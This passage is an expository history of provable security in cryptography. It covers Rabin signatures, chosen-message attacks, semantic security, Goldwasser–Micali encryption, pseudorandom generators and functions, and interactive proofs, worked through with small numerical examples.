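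If the program takes F steps per root, the reduction factors N in about 2F + 2 log₂ N steps on average. Rabin also covered programs that usually fail. If a program finds roots for only one square in a thousand, the reduction keeps drawing new values of x and needs about 2,000 runs. So if factoring N is infeasible, forging must be hard for nearly every message. The knapsack ciphers lacked this average-case guarantee. Rabin stressed its commercial value, because a forger who could sign even one percent of messages might use a computer to search those messages for a useful payment order.

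### The reduction as an attack

The reduction needs something that returns square roots modulo N, and the signer does that. An adversary can pick a random x, ask the signer to sign x² and compute the same greatest common divisor. With N = 77, an adversary who picks 2 asks for a signature on 4, receives 9 and finds the factor 7. An adversary who had picked 9 or 68 would learn nothing from the same signature and would try again. Each request reveals the secret key with probability one half.

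Rabin's theorem was correct, but it did not cover adversaries who can get messages of their choice signed. Rabin had noticed this danger, and in his full scheme the signer appends a random suffix (of 60 bits, for example) to the message, compresses the result with a public hash function into a number below N, and takes a root of that number. The adversary therefore cannot control which number the signer takes a root of.

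This repair also broke the proof, because a forger of padded signatures no longer finds roots of numbers that the reduction chooses. According to *Proving tight security for Rabin–Williams signatures* (Bernstein, 2008), attacks on the full scheme do yield a factoring algorithm if they work with an idealised, perfectly random hash function. Cryptographers adopted that kind of proof only in the 1990s.

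Small changes in the signing procedure can matter just as much. Suppose the signer hashes messages without a suffix and picks one of the four roots at random. If the signer makes a new choice each time, someone who gets the same message signed twice may receive two roots such as 2 and 9, which are enough to factor N. If the signer instead reuses the old signature when asked to sign the same message again, Bernstein proves the scheme secure, again for an idealised hash function. We have to state what the adversary may ask for before we can call either version secure or insecure.

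### Separating powers from goals

*A "Paradoxical" Solution to the Signature Problem* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1984) gives a definition that does this. The three expanded on it in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988), where they complained that people called signature schemes "secure" without saying which attacks they resisted, and that it was therefore no surprise when an unforeseen attack broke them.

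They treated the adversary's powers and its goal as separate choices. The weakest adversary has only the public key. A stronger one also sees signatures on messages it did not choose, and a still stronger one sees signatures on a list of messages it fixed in advance. The strongest chooses each message after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. The most ambitious goal is to find the secret key. Less ambitious goals are to find another way to sign every message, to sign one particular message, and to sign any new message at all, even a meaningless one.

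The early schemes failed in different combinations:

| Scheme | What the adversary has | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle–Hellman knapsack, used for signatures | The public key | Sign every message |
| Square roots, without hashing | The public key | Sign some message, but not one it chooses |
| RSA, without hashing | Signatures on chosen messages | Sign a particular new message |
| Square roots, without hashing | Signatures on chosen messages | Find the secret key |

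The scheme also has a milder weakness. Anyone can pick a signature first and square it to get the message it signs. For example, 10² = 100 leaves remainder 23 when divided by 77, so 10 is a valid signature on the message 23. The RSA forgery works because the product of two signatures is a signature on the product of the two messages.

A security proof can fall short by covering only weak adversaries or by ruling out only an ambitious goal. Rabin's theorem ruled out a modest goal, forging a signature on a given message, but only for adversaries with weak powers. For a later scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, a proof showed that even an adversary with the strongest powers could not find the secret key without factoring. John Pollard then forged signatures on arbitrary messages from the public key alone, without finding the secret key.

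Goldwasser and colleagues therefore combined the strongest powers with the least ambitious goal. In the form of a security game, their definition reads as follows:

1. The challenger generates a pair of keys at random and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary asks for signatures on as many messages as it has time for, choosing each after seeing the previous answers.
3. The adversary outputs a message and a signature. It wins if the signature is valid and it never asked for a signature on that message.

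A scheme is unforgeable under chosen-message attack if every efficient adversary wins with at most negligible probability. Letting the adversary choose which messages get signed is realistic, since a notary has to sign more or less any document that a client brings. The adversary may also request a signature on the same message more than once. Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, point out that this might help it when signing is random, as it does when the signer draws a fresh square root each time.

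The definition counts a forged signature on any new message, even a meaningless one, though such a forgery is often only a nuisance. Counting only harmful forgeries would require specifying which messages are harmful, and that depends on what people use the signatures for.

It also makes the winning condition easy to check. Anyone with the public key and the list of requests can run the verification algorithm on the forged signature and see whether the message is on the list, without knowing the secret key or understanding how the adversary produced the forgery.

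Cryptographers took the bound on the adversary's running time from complexity theory. This bound limits what the adversary can compute from the information it has, but cryptographers had to decide for themselves what information it gets.

### The paradox

Many cryptographers believed that no scheme could meet such a definition and also have a proof that forging is as hard as factoring. Any such proof would contain a method for factoring that uses a forger as a subroutine. It seemed that an adversary could therefore break the scheme by following this method and asking the real signer for a genuine signature whenever it called for a forged one. H. C. Williams published this argument in 1980. Goldwasser, Rivest and colleagues later wrote that Williams had been "misled by Rivest".

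The argument assumes that the real signer can replace the forger in the reduction. This is true in Rabin's proof because the reduction needs only roots modulo the signer's own N. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest designed a scheme whose reduction runs the forger on a public key that the reduction prepares. A real signer signs only under their own key, so their signatures can't replace the forger's.

Their scheme uses pairs of one-to-one functions f₀ and f₁ for which it is hard to find a "claw", meaning inputs x and y with f₀(x) = f₁(y). Such pairs exist if factoring is hard. Roughly, f₀(x) is x² and f₁(y) is 4y² modulo N, with restrictions on N and on the inputs. In a claw, x and 2y are square roots of the same number modulo N, and the restrictions ensure they are not opposites, so Rabin's calculation gives a factor of N.

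To sign the message 011 from a public starting value r, the owner of the pair finds a t with f₀(f₁(f₁(t))) = r. Anyone can check this by applying the functions. If somebody then signs the message 001 from the same r, they have a t′ with f₀(f₀(f₁(t′))) = r. Since f₀ is one-to-one, f₁(f₁(t)) must equal f₀(f₁(t′)), which is a claw. The same argument works for any two different messages because the scheme encodes them so that none is the beginning of another. A forger who reuses a starting value has therefore found a claw, and the honest signer needs a new starting value for every message.

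The reduction has to answer the forger's requests without being able to invert the functions. If the message were known beforehand, the reduction could pick t first and compute r from it, but the forger chooses messages only after seeing the public key. The scheme solves this problem by signing in two steps with two pairs of functions, f and g, each with its own modulus. The signer first uses f to certify a fresh random starting value, through a chain of certificates that leads back to a root r in the public key. The signer then uses g to sign the message from that starting value.

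Given a number N to factor, the reduction makes the other modulus itself, so it knows that one's factors. It can then sign in either of two ways:

- If N belongs to g, it waits for the message, picks t, computes the starting value from t and certifies that value by inverting f.
- If N belongs to f, it picks all the starting values in advance and computes the certificates back towards the root. The root r is the last thing it computes, and it puts this r in the public key. When messages arrive, it signs them by inverting g.

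Both ways produce keys and signatures with exactly the same probabilities as an honest signer's, so the forger can't aim its forgery at the modulus whose factors the reduction already knows. A forged signature must differ from the genuine ones at some point, where it either yields a claw for f or g or inverts f at a random value. An algorithm that can invert f at a random value can also find claws.

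An adversary who tried the second way against a real signer would need signatures under the r it had computed, but the real signer's r is different and fixed. For the same reason, the definition has to take the probability of success over the random choice of the public key, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that their proof depends critically on this.

### What a reduction establishes

Like any reduction, this one rules out every efficient attack that fits the game, known or not, as long as factoring is hard. Bellare and Micali showed in *How To Sign Given Any Trapdoor Function* that any trapdoor permutation (a one-to-one trapdoor function from a set onto itself) is enough to meet the definition, so it does not depend on factoring. Koblitz and Menezes, who often criticize security proofs, write that the definition has stood the test of time.

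The guarantee covers only what the game lets the adversary see. In the game, the adversary receives signatures. A real adversary may also be able to measure how long the signer's computer took to produce them or how much power it used, and either can reveal information about the secret key. Attacks that use these measurements can break a scheme without contradicting its proof. Koblitz and Menezes list them under inadequate definitions in their later review, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*.

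A proof can also fail to apply because a component doesn't meet the proof's assumptions. Bernstein's proof for signers who repeat their old signatures assumes an ideal hash function, so that nobody could feasibly find two messages with the same hash value. Leurent and Nguyen point out that one such pair would be enough to reveal the secret key. The signer treats the two messages as different and picks a root for each, so the adversary may receive two different square roots of the same number, such as 2 and 9, which are both square roots of 4 modulo 77.

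## Probabilistic encryption and semantic security

An eavesdropper may learn something valuable from a ciphertext without being able to decrypt it. This makes a failure of encryption harder to identify than a forgery, which is a valid signature that the signer never made. A protocol for playing poker by telephone leaked information in this way, and in 1982 the problem led Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali to a new definition of secrecy.

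### Marked cards

In *Mental Poker* (1979), Shamir, Rivest and Adleman asked how two players who don't trust each other can deal cards by exchanging messages. They first proved that this is impossible if the players have unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice and Bob each draw one card from a deck of three. The messages they exchange must leave exactly two possibilities for Alice's card. If the messages left only one, Bob could work out the card, and if they left three, one would be the card in Bob's hand. The same is true of Bob's card. But two pairs from a deck of three always overlap, so the same messages could end with both players holding the same card.

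Shamir and colleagues proposed a protocol for players with ordinary computers. A player with secret key K encrypts card number x as the remainder when x^K is divided by a large prime p. If both players encrypt a card, the result is the same whoever goes first. Bob encrypts all 52 cards, shuffles them and sends them to Alice. Alice picks five for Bob, who decrypts them. She then picks five more for herself, adds her own layer of encryption and sends them to Bob, who removes his layer and returns them. Only Alice can remove the remaining layer.

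The protocol required that nobody could feasibly compute a key from a card and its encryption. Fortune and Merritt (1985), in *Poker Protocols*, explain why this was not enough. A number is a square modulo p, or quadratic residue, if it leaves the same remainder as x² for some whole number x. Half the numbers from 1 to p − 1 are squares, and a fast test recognises them. Keys in this protocol must be odd, and an odd power of a number is a square exactly when the number itself is, so an encrypted card reveals whether the original card is a square. For p = 11, the squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. With the key 3, card 3 becomes 5, which is a square, and card 2 becomes 8, which isn't.

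Richard Lipton noticed that a player can therefore tell which of the opponent's encrypted cards are squares. Without decrypting anything, the player learns about one bit per card, which halves the possibilities for each. The players could renumber the cards so that all of them are squares, but other information might still leak. If p − 1 is divisible by 3, for example, the same trick works with cubes.

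### Why "hard to decrypt" is too weak

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, argued that every public-key system of the time had similar weaknesses. They likened encrypting with a trapdoor function to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Close friends will still recognise the person, and strangers can still see their height and hair colour.

The friends correspond to messages of a special form. A function that is hard to invert on random inputs might be easy to invert on English sentences, and Rabin's theorem does not rule this out. Suppose a program finds square roots modulo N only when the root is an English sentence. Rabin's reduction squares a random number, which is practically never a sentence, so the program returns nothing. If the reduction starts from a sentence instead, the program returns the same sentence, which doesn't help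 to factor N. The program could therefore decrypt messages written in English without giving anyone a factoring algorithm.

A function that is hard to invert can still reveal partial information about its input. For suitable g and p, nobody knows an efficient way to recover x from the remainder of g^x on division by p, but the last bit of x is 0 exactly when that remainder is a square modulo p, which is easy to check. Hiding a one-bit message inside a random string doesn't solve the problem. Donald Johnson suggested a string of 100 bits in which the first seven give the position of the message bit among the other 93. A trapdoor function applied to this string could still reveal those seven bits and one of the others, and an eavesdropper would then guess the message correctly about 50.5% of the time.

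### Semantic security

Goldwasser and Micali's first definition covered only yes-or-no questions that are easy to answer from the message, and their proof assumed all messages were equally likely. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) removed both restrictions. A scheme is semantically secure if whatever an efficient adversary can compute about the message from the ciphertext, it can compute nearly as well without the ciphertext.

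To make this exact, let the adversary see the public key pk and choose a way of drawing random messages of equal length, as well as a function f of the message. The value f(m) is the information it is after. Write b for the probability of the most likely value of f(m). Someone who hasn't seen the ciphertext can be right with probability b by always guessing this value, and no strategy does better. The challenger draws a message m and encrypts it as c. The scheme is semantically secure if, for every efficient adversary A,

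Pr[A(pk, c) = f(m)] ≤ b + ε(n)

for some negligible function ε. (If the choices depend on the key, b is an average over keys.)

Suppose m is a random playing card. Then b is 1/2 if f(m) is the card's colour and 1/4 if f(m) is its suit. If f(m) is whether the card is an ace, an adversary who always answers "no" is right 12 times out of 13, so an adversary with that success rate has learned nothing from the ciphertext.

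The function f can be anything, even a function no algorithm can compute. The definition therefore doesn't need a list of facts worth hiding, just as the definition of unforgeability doesn't need a list of harmful messages.

Goldwasser and Micali describe semantic security as a version of Shannon's perfect secrecy for adversaries with polynomially bounded resources. Both definitions compare the adversary's position before and after it sees the ciphertext, whatever it knew beforehand. Shannon's definition compares the probabilities of the messages, which no public-key system can keep unchanged, because the public key and the ciphertext together determine the message. Semantic security instead compares how often an efficient algorithm can produce the right answer about the message, and it allows a negligible improvement.

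### The indistinguishability game

The same 1984 paper gives a second definition, which adapts the two-message game for perfect secrecy to public keys. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one. The adversary then chooses two messages of equal length, the challenger picks one at random and encrypts it, and the adversary wins by guessing which one was encrypted.

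A scheme has indistinguishable encryptions if every efficient adversary wins with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount.

A scheme meets this definition exactly when it is semantically secure. Goldwasser and Micali proved that indistinguishability implies semantic security. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a short proof of both directions for functions f whose values an efficient algorithm can check.

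One direction is almost immediate. Suppose an adversary wins the game with the messages m₀ and m₁. Let both messages be equally likely, and let f(m₀) = 0 and f(m₁) = 1. Then b is 1/2, and the adversary's guess in the game is also a guess at f(m) that is right noticeably more often than half the time.

For the other direction, suppose A can guess f(m) from the ciphertext with probability b + ε. A second adversary, B, can use A to win the game. B draws two messages, m₀ and m₁, independently from the distribution used in A's attack, and runs A on the challenger's ciphertext. If A's answer equals f of exactly one of the two messages, B guesses that message. Otherwise B flips a coin. A's answer equals f of the encrypted message with probability b + ε. The other message is independent of the ciphertext, so the answer equals f of that message with probability at most b. B wins with probability one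 half plus half the difference between these probabilities, which is at least 1/2 + ε/2. For example, an adversary who can tell a card's colour from the ciphertext 60% of the time can win the game 55% of the time.

This proof works only if A's answer can be compared with f(m₀) and f(m₁). Goldwasser and Micali's longer proof covers functions for which that comparison can't be made. If no efficient adversary can find two messages with distinguishable encryptions, then A gives any particular answer about as often for one encrypted message as for another. Its answer is therefore almost independent of m, so it can't match f(m) noticeably more often than b.

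Semantic security is closer to what users want to know about a scheme, but a direct proof would have to cover every function of the message and every way of drawing messages. Cryptographers therefore use the game in their proofs, because it has only two messages and a one-bit answer, and the equivalence extends the result to all partial information.

### Why encryption has to be random

RSA and Rabin's scheme are deterministic, so a message always has the same ciphertext under a given key. No deterministic public-key scheme can meet either definition. In the game, the adversary can encrypt m₀ with the public key, compare the result with the challenger's ciphertext, and win every time. Someone who intercepts an encrypted playing card can likewise encrypt all 52 cards and look for a match.

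An adversary can break the semantic security of a deterministic scheme by checking whether the ciphertext of m is even. If encryption means squaring modulo 77, the message 2 becomes 4, which is even, and the message 3 becomes 9, which is odd. Anyone who sees the ciphertext therefore learns this fact about the message. If the possible messages were "yes" and "no", it could reveal which one was sent.

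The sender must draw from so many possible ciphertexts for each message that the chance of a repetition is negligible. If each message had only 100 equally likely ciphertexts, an adversary who encrypted m₀ once would match the challenger's ciphertext one time in 100 when m₀ was the message, and never otherwise.

### Encrypting a bit with squares

Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts one bit at a time. Its public key consists of N, the product of two large secret primes, and a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. With the small primes 7 and 11, for example, N is 77 and y can be 6, because 6 is not among the squares modulo 7 (1, 2 and 4) or modulo 11 (1, 3, 4, 5 and 9).

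For each bit, the sender picks a new random number r that has no factor in common with N. The ciphertext is r² modulo N for a 0 and y × r² modulo N for a 1. With y = 6, a 1 becomes 6 × 4 = 24 if r = 2 and 6 × 9 = 54 if r = 3.

The receiver, who knows the primes, checks whether the ciphertext is a square modulo 7 by raising it to the power (7 − 1)/2 = 3 and dividing by 7. The remainder is 1 for squares and 6 for non-squares. Here 24 leaves remainder 3, and 3³ = 27 leaves 6, so 24 is not a square and the bit is 1. With r = 2, a 0 would have been encrypted as 4, and 4³ = 64 leaves 1.

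Of the 60 numbers below 77 that share no factor with it, 15 are squares modulo both primes, 15 modulo neither and 30 modulo exactly one. Anyone can quickly calculate a number's Jacobi symbol without knowing the primes, and it is −1 for the last group and +1 for the other two. This is why y can't be a square modulo just one of the primes. If y were 2, which is a square modulo 7 but not modulo 11, every encrypted 1 would have the symbol −1 and every encrypted 0 the symbol +1. With y = 6, all ciphertexts have the symbol +1.

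Nobody knows an efficient way to distinguish the two groups with symbol +1 without the factors of N, although Gauss discussed the problem in 1801. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish them for more than a negligible fraction of keys. A fast factoring algorithm would refute this assumption, but the problem might be easier than factoring.

The scheme is wasteful, because every bit of the message becomes a number as long as N. With a 2,048-bit N, a kilobyte of text becomes two megabytes.

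### The reduction

Suppose a program A can tell encrypted bits apart slightly better than by guessing. Say it answers "1" for 55% of the encryptions of 1 and for 45% of the encryptions of 0. We can use it to decide whether any given number q with symbol +1 is a square modulo N:

1. Pick a random r and run A on q × r² modulo N.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times with new values of r and count how often A answers "1".
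3. Compare the count with A's behaviour on random squares, which anyone can generate.

The product q × r² is a random encryption of 0 if q is a square and of 1 if it is not. For example, q = 24 gives 19 with r = 2 and 62 with r = 3, and neither is a square. The count will be close to 450 if q is a square and close to 550 if it is not, so a cutoff of 500 gives the wrong answer less than once in a thousand times. A also needs a suitable y as part of the public key. Half of all numbers with symbol +1 are suitable, so the reduction can try random ones until A's answers show a difference.

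For longer messages, the proof changes one of the two messages into the other one bit at a time. A's behaviour must change noticeably at some step, and the reduction puts q × r² in the position of the bit changed at that step and encrypts the other bits itself.

Program A only had to do slightly better than guessing on random ciphertexts, yet the reduction decides the question for every q. So for a given N, the problem is either hard on average or easy for every q. Cryptographers had been unable to derive average-case hardness from worst-case hardness for NP-complete problems, but here the step takes one multiplication by a random square. The reduction works only within a single key, so the assumption still has to cover nearly every N. The definition does not depend on this assumption, since Andrew Yao showed that any one-to-one trapdoor function is enough to build a scheme of this kind.

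Goldwasser and Micali used the scheme to deal cards. Each player encrypts a shuffled deck, with six bits per card and a separate N for each card. To draw from Bob's deck, Alice must learn the factors of one N without Bob finding out which. For every card, a coin-flipping procedure gives Alice a random number x that Bob can't see. Alice sends Bob x² modulo N and reports a Jacobi symbol for x, and Bob returns a square root with that symbol. For the 51 cards she doesn't want, Alice reports the true symbol and gets back x or −x. For the card she wants, she reports the wrong symbol and gets a different root, which lets her factor N by Rabin's calculation. For example, if N = 77 and x = 2, the true symbol is −1, so Alice reports +1 and Bob returns 9 or 68.

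They proved that a player who could answer any yes-or-no question about a hidden card with a 1% advantage could also decide quadratic residuosity. As Fortune and Merritt point out, the protocol works only for two players. Each removes only the cards in their own hand from their own deck, so a third player who drew from one player's deck might get a card in the other player's hand.

### Disagreement about the definition

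By 1987 there was some evidence that the definition was the right one. Yao had proposed a third definition, and in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987) showed that all three were equivalent. A year later, Charles Rackoff told a conference that most existing definitions, including those in the joint paper, were too liberal. In *A Basic Theory of Public and Private Cryptosystems*, Rackoff (1990) objected that a scheme could satisfy them and still be trivial to break for an adversary who chooses what gets encrypted.

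In the game above, the adversary receives the public key before it names the two messages, and this order matters. In the version that Dodis and Ruhl take from Micali and colleagues, the messages are fixed before the challenger generates the key. Suppose somebody modifies a secure scheme so that it sends a message in the clear if the message equals the public key, and encrypts every other message as before. Two messages fixed in advance will almost never equal a random key, so the modified scheme still passes that version. An adversary who sees the key first can name it as one of the messages and win every time, so the game above excludes such schemes.

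Rackoff proposed a game in which the adversary chooses the message one bit at a time while watching the encrypted traffic. When the adversary asks, the challenger picks the next bit at random. The adversary can then choose more bits before guessing the random one.

Rackoff also found the usual definition of a cryptosystem too strict, because it required decryption to be right every time. Many proposed schemes found primes using randomised tests, which occasionally accept a number that isn't prime, so Rackoff allowed a small probability of error.

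Even the stronger game covers only adversaries who listen. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, someone who can alter messages can flip an encrypted bit without knowing its value by multiplying the ciphertext by y. For example, multiplying the ciphertext 24 by y = 6 gives 144, which is 67 modulo 77. Since 67 is a square modulo both primes, the encrypted 1 has become a 0. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged in 1982 that their scheme did not resist adversaries who change messages or get access to the decryption equipment. Definitions that cover such adversaries have to give them more powers in the game.

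As with signatures, complexity theory provided the limits on the adversary and the method of reduction. The idea of comparing the adversary's guess with one made without the ciphertext came from Shannon, and card games showed why the definition had to protect every bit. In Rackoff's words, a security theorem is "only as meaningful as the definition of security is good", and no theorem could prove that the definition covered every realistic attack.

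## Pseudorandom generators and zero-knowledge proofs

An encryption scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can tell encryptions of one message from those of another. The same comparison can be made between any two random sources of strings, and by the mid-1980s cryptographers had used it to define two much older notions, randomness and knowledge.

Let X and Y be two sources, each of which produces a random string for every value of the security parameter n. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm A, the difference

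|Pr[A(x) = 1] − Pr[A(y) = 1]|

is negligible, where x comes from X and y from Y. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, describe A as a judge who receives a string and has to name its source. If the sources are indistinguishable, the verdict has almost nothing to do with where the string came from.

Even a judge with unlimited time cannot tell apart two sources that give nearly the same probability to every string. Cryptographers need pairs of sources that differ greatly but that no efficient judge can tell apart. According to Goldwasser, efficient algorithms can produce such a pair if and only if one-way functions exist.

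### Randomness as what tests cannot detect

Cryptographic programs use many random bits, and truly random bits are slow to collect. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a long sequence. Programmers used to judge generators by a fixed list of statistical tests, such as whether 0 and 1 appear about equally often. A popular type, the linear congruential generator, multiplies the last number by a, adds b and takes the remainder after dividing by n. It passes many such tests when a, b and n are well chosen. But each difference between successive numbers is a times the previous difference, modulo n, so someone who knows n can often work out a from three outputs. Joan Plumstead showed how to predict the sequence even when a, b and n are secret.

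Kolmogorov complexity gives a stricter standard, but no generator can meet it, because the generator and its seed together are a short program for the output.

In *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits* (1984, first presented in 1982), Blum and Micali proposed defining randomness relative to an observer with a specified amount of computing power. For example, someone betting on a coin as it spins in the air is right only half the time, even with a pocket calculator, although the laws of motion already determine how it will land. With a computer that could photograph the coin and calculate its speed, the bettor might be right 51% of the time.

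Their generators have to pass the next-bit test, which requires that, for any i, no efficient algorithm that sees the first i bits of the output can guess the next bit with probability noticeably above one half. Working with bits avoided a weakness in an earlier generator by Shamir, which produced whole numbers that were hard to predict but could still have had a special form, such as all lying in a narrow range.

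Also in 1982, Andrew Yao gave the definition of a pseudorandom generator that is now standard. The generator is an efficient deterministic algorithm whose output is longer than its seed and computationally indistinguishable from a truly random string of the same length. The output must pass every efficient test, including tests nobody has thought of yet.

A pseudorandom generator can't pass every inefficient test. A generator that stretches 128 bits to 256 has at most 2^128 possible outputs, or 2^-128 of all 256-bit strings. A test that tried every seed would recognise all of the generator's outputs and almost never accept a random string.

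### The hybrid argument

Yao proved that a generator that passes the next-bit test passes all efficient tests, as his definition requires, even though the next-bit test is only one kind of test and looks much weaker than the definition. The proof is a hybrid argument, the technique that Goldwasser and Micali had used to extend security from single encrypted bits to whole messages.

Suppose an efficient test T outputs 1 more often on the generator's m-bit outputs than on random strings, and that the difference in probability is ε. (If T outputs 1 less often, swap its answers.) For each i from 0 to m, let the hybrid H_i be a string whose first i bits come from the generator and whose other m − i bits are random. H_0 is then completely random, and H_m is a genuine output. Write p_i for the probability that T outputs 1 on H_i. Then

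ε = p_m − p_0 = (p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_m − p_(m−1)).

The m terms on the right side add up to ε, so p_(i+1) − p_i is at least ε/m for at least one i.

H_i and H_(i+1) differ only in bit i + 1, which is random in H_i and comes from the generator in H_(i+1). This makes it possible to turn T into a predictor:

1. Take the first i bits of the generator's output, and add a random bit b and then m − i − 1 further random bits.
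2. Run T on the result.
3. If T outputs 1, guess that the generator's next bit is b. Otherwise guess the opposite.

Let q be the probability that T outputs 1 when b happens to equal the generator's next bit, and r the probability when it does not. The string in step 1 is distributed like H_(i+1) when b is right, so q = p_(i+1). Since b is right half the time, p_i = (q + r)/2. The predictor succeeds with probability

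q/2 + (1 − r)/2 = 1/2 + (q − r)/2 = 1/2 + (p_(i+1) − p_i) ≥ 1/2 + ε/m.

For example, a test with an advantage of 10% on 1,000-bit outputs gives a predictor that is right at least 50.01% of the time. Picking i at random, instead of finding the best i, still gives the predictor an average gain of exactly ε/m.

Losing a factor of m is acceptable in the asymptotic theory because m is polynomial in n. With 2^n hybrids, the bound would be negligible and the argument would prove nothing. The predictor has to make the hybrids itself, so they must also be easy to produce.

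### From one-way functions to generators

Blum and Micali built a generator from a one-way function f that maps a set one-to-one onto itself. They also needed a hard-core bit B(x), which is easy to compute from x but which no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) noticeably better than by flipping a coin. Their candidate for f(x) was the remainder when g^x is divided by a prime p. The last bit of x is easy to compute from this f(x), so they used a bit that amounts to whether x is in the upper half of its range. They proved that anyone who could guess this bit from f(x) noticeably more than half the time could compute x.

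The generator starts from a random x₀, computes x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁) and so on, then outputs the hard-core bits in reverse order, ending with B(x₀). With p = 13, g = 2 and the seed 3, the first five values are 3, 8, 9, 5 and 6. Only 8 and 9 are in the upper half, so the bits are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the output is 00110.

The reverse order makes the proof short. Someone who has f(x) for an unknown random x can compute all the bits that precede B(x) in the output by repeatedly applying f. An algorithm that predicts the next bit could then predict B(x) from f(x), which contradicts the assumption that B is hard-core.

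In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a hard-core bit that works for every one-way function. The bit depends on the function's input x and a public random string r. It is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if x = 1011 and r = 0110, only the second and third positions count. In x these hold 0 and 1, so the bit is 1.

For one-way functions that are not one-to-one, the construction can fail. Many inputs may lead to the same output, so f(x) need not be evenly distributed, and repeated applications of f may end up at values that are easy to invert. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999), in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function*, solved this problem by working with entropy, which measures how many truly random bits a source is worth. No function can increase entropy, but its output can be indistinguishable from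 that of a source with more entropy. Their construction has four stages:

1. Use hard-core bits to make a function whose output seems to have slightly more entropy than it does.
2. Run many independent copies, so that the small surpluses add up and the total varies little.
3. Apply random hash functions, which turn this uneven randomness into nearly uniform bits. The result is a little longer than the seed.
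4. Stretch it further by using part of each output as the next seed and publishing the rest. A hybrid argument shows that this is safe.

The converse is much easier. If somebody could invert a generator that at least doubles the length of its seed, a test could run the inverter on any string and check whether the resulting seed generates that string. The check would often succeed on the generator's outputs and almost never on random strings. Pseudorandom generators therefore exist if and only if one-way functions do.

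The original construction is far too inefficient to use. Holenstein's *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* gives its seed length as proportional to n^8. If the constant factor is 1, the seed for n = 100 is about 10^16 bits, or more than a petabyte. *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions* (Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan, 2013) presents a simpler and more efficient construction.

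### Pseudorandom functions

A truly random function from n-bit strings to n-bit strings is a table with 2^n independent entries. For n = 128, the table has 2^135 bits, so nobody could store it. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to replace the table with a function f_s that anyone with the n-bit key s can compute quickly.

Their definition uses a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger picks either f_s with a random key or a truly random function. The adversary asks for the function's values at inputs of its choice, seeing each answer before choosing the next input, and then guesses which kind it is. The functions are pseudorandom if every efficient adversary is right with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount. Goldreich and colleagues compare this to the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions a hidden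 machine. They also quote Turing's challenge to predict the replies of a small program on a Manchester computer from its earlier replies.

The construction needs a generator G that doubles the length of its seed. G₀(s) is the left half of its output on seed s, and G₁(s) is the right half. Each bit of the input determines which half to keep at that step. Computing f_s(011), for example, means running G on s and keeping the left half, running G on that and keeping the right half, then running G once more and keeping the right half again. An n-bit input takes n runs of G, although the possible paths form a tree with 2^n endpoints.

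The proof works down the tree level by level and replaces only the values that the adversary's questions reach, because replacing these endpoints one at a time would take 2^n steps, too many for a useful hybrid argument. For q questions this takes at most nq steps, so an adversary with advantage ε gives a test that distinguishes G's outputs from random strings with advantage at least ε/(nq).

Pseudorandom functions let people encrypt long messages with a short key. To send an n-bit block m, the sender picks a random r and sends r and f_s(r) ⊕ m. The receiver computes f_s(r) and XORs it with the second part to recover m. This works like a one-time pad with a fresh pad for every r, so two people who share 128 bits can safely exchange far more text than Shannon's bound allows for perfect secrecy.

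### Knowledge and interactive proofs

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff asked how much knowledge one party gains from a conversation with another. They contrasted their approach with logical models in which everyone knows all the consequences of what they have been told, so that anyone who sees a number N already knows its prime factors.

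Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined knowledge relative to computing power, as Blum and Micali had done for randomness. A message conveys knowledge if it contains the result of a computation that the receiver could not feasibly have done. A hundred coin flips carry 100 bits of information but no knowledge, because the receiver could have flipped the coins. The factors of a large number N give no information, in Shannon's sense, to someone who already has N, but they may convey a lot of knowledge.

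This approach led to the question of whether a proof could convey nothing except that the statement is true. The usual way to prove that a knapsack problem has a solution is to show the solution, which tells the listener much more than that one exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues first had to widen the notion of a proof. A solution to a problem in NP is like a proof in a book, which readers check alone. They wanted to include proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where students can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier who runs in polynomial time and can flip coins. (Some proposals for supervising AI systems use this model.) The proof must meet two conditions:

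- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with at most negligible probability, whatever the prover does.

Suppose the prover wants to show that y is not a square modulo N. In each round the verifier picks a random r, flips a coin, and sends either r² or y × r² modulo N, and the prover must say which. With N = 77, y = 6 and r = 2, these are 4 and 24. If y is not a square, exactly one of the two numbers is a square, so the prover can always tell which one the verifier sent. If y is a square, both are random squares and the prover can only guess. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is below one in a million.

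An honest verifier learns nothing else, since it knows each answer before it asks. But a dishonest one could send some other number and find out whether it is a square. The verifier's numbers have the same form as encrypted bits in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. A key owner who used this proof to show that y was valid would therefore decrypt intercepted bits for anyone who sent them. In the repaired protocol, the verifier must first show that it formed its question correctly.

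### The simulation definition

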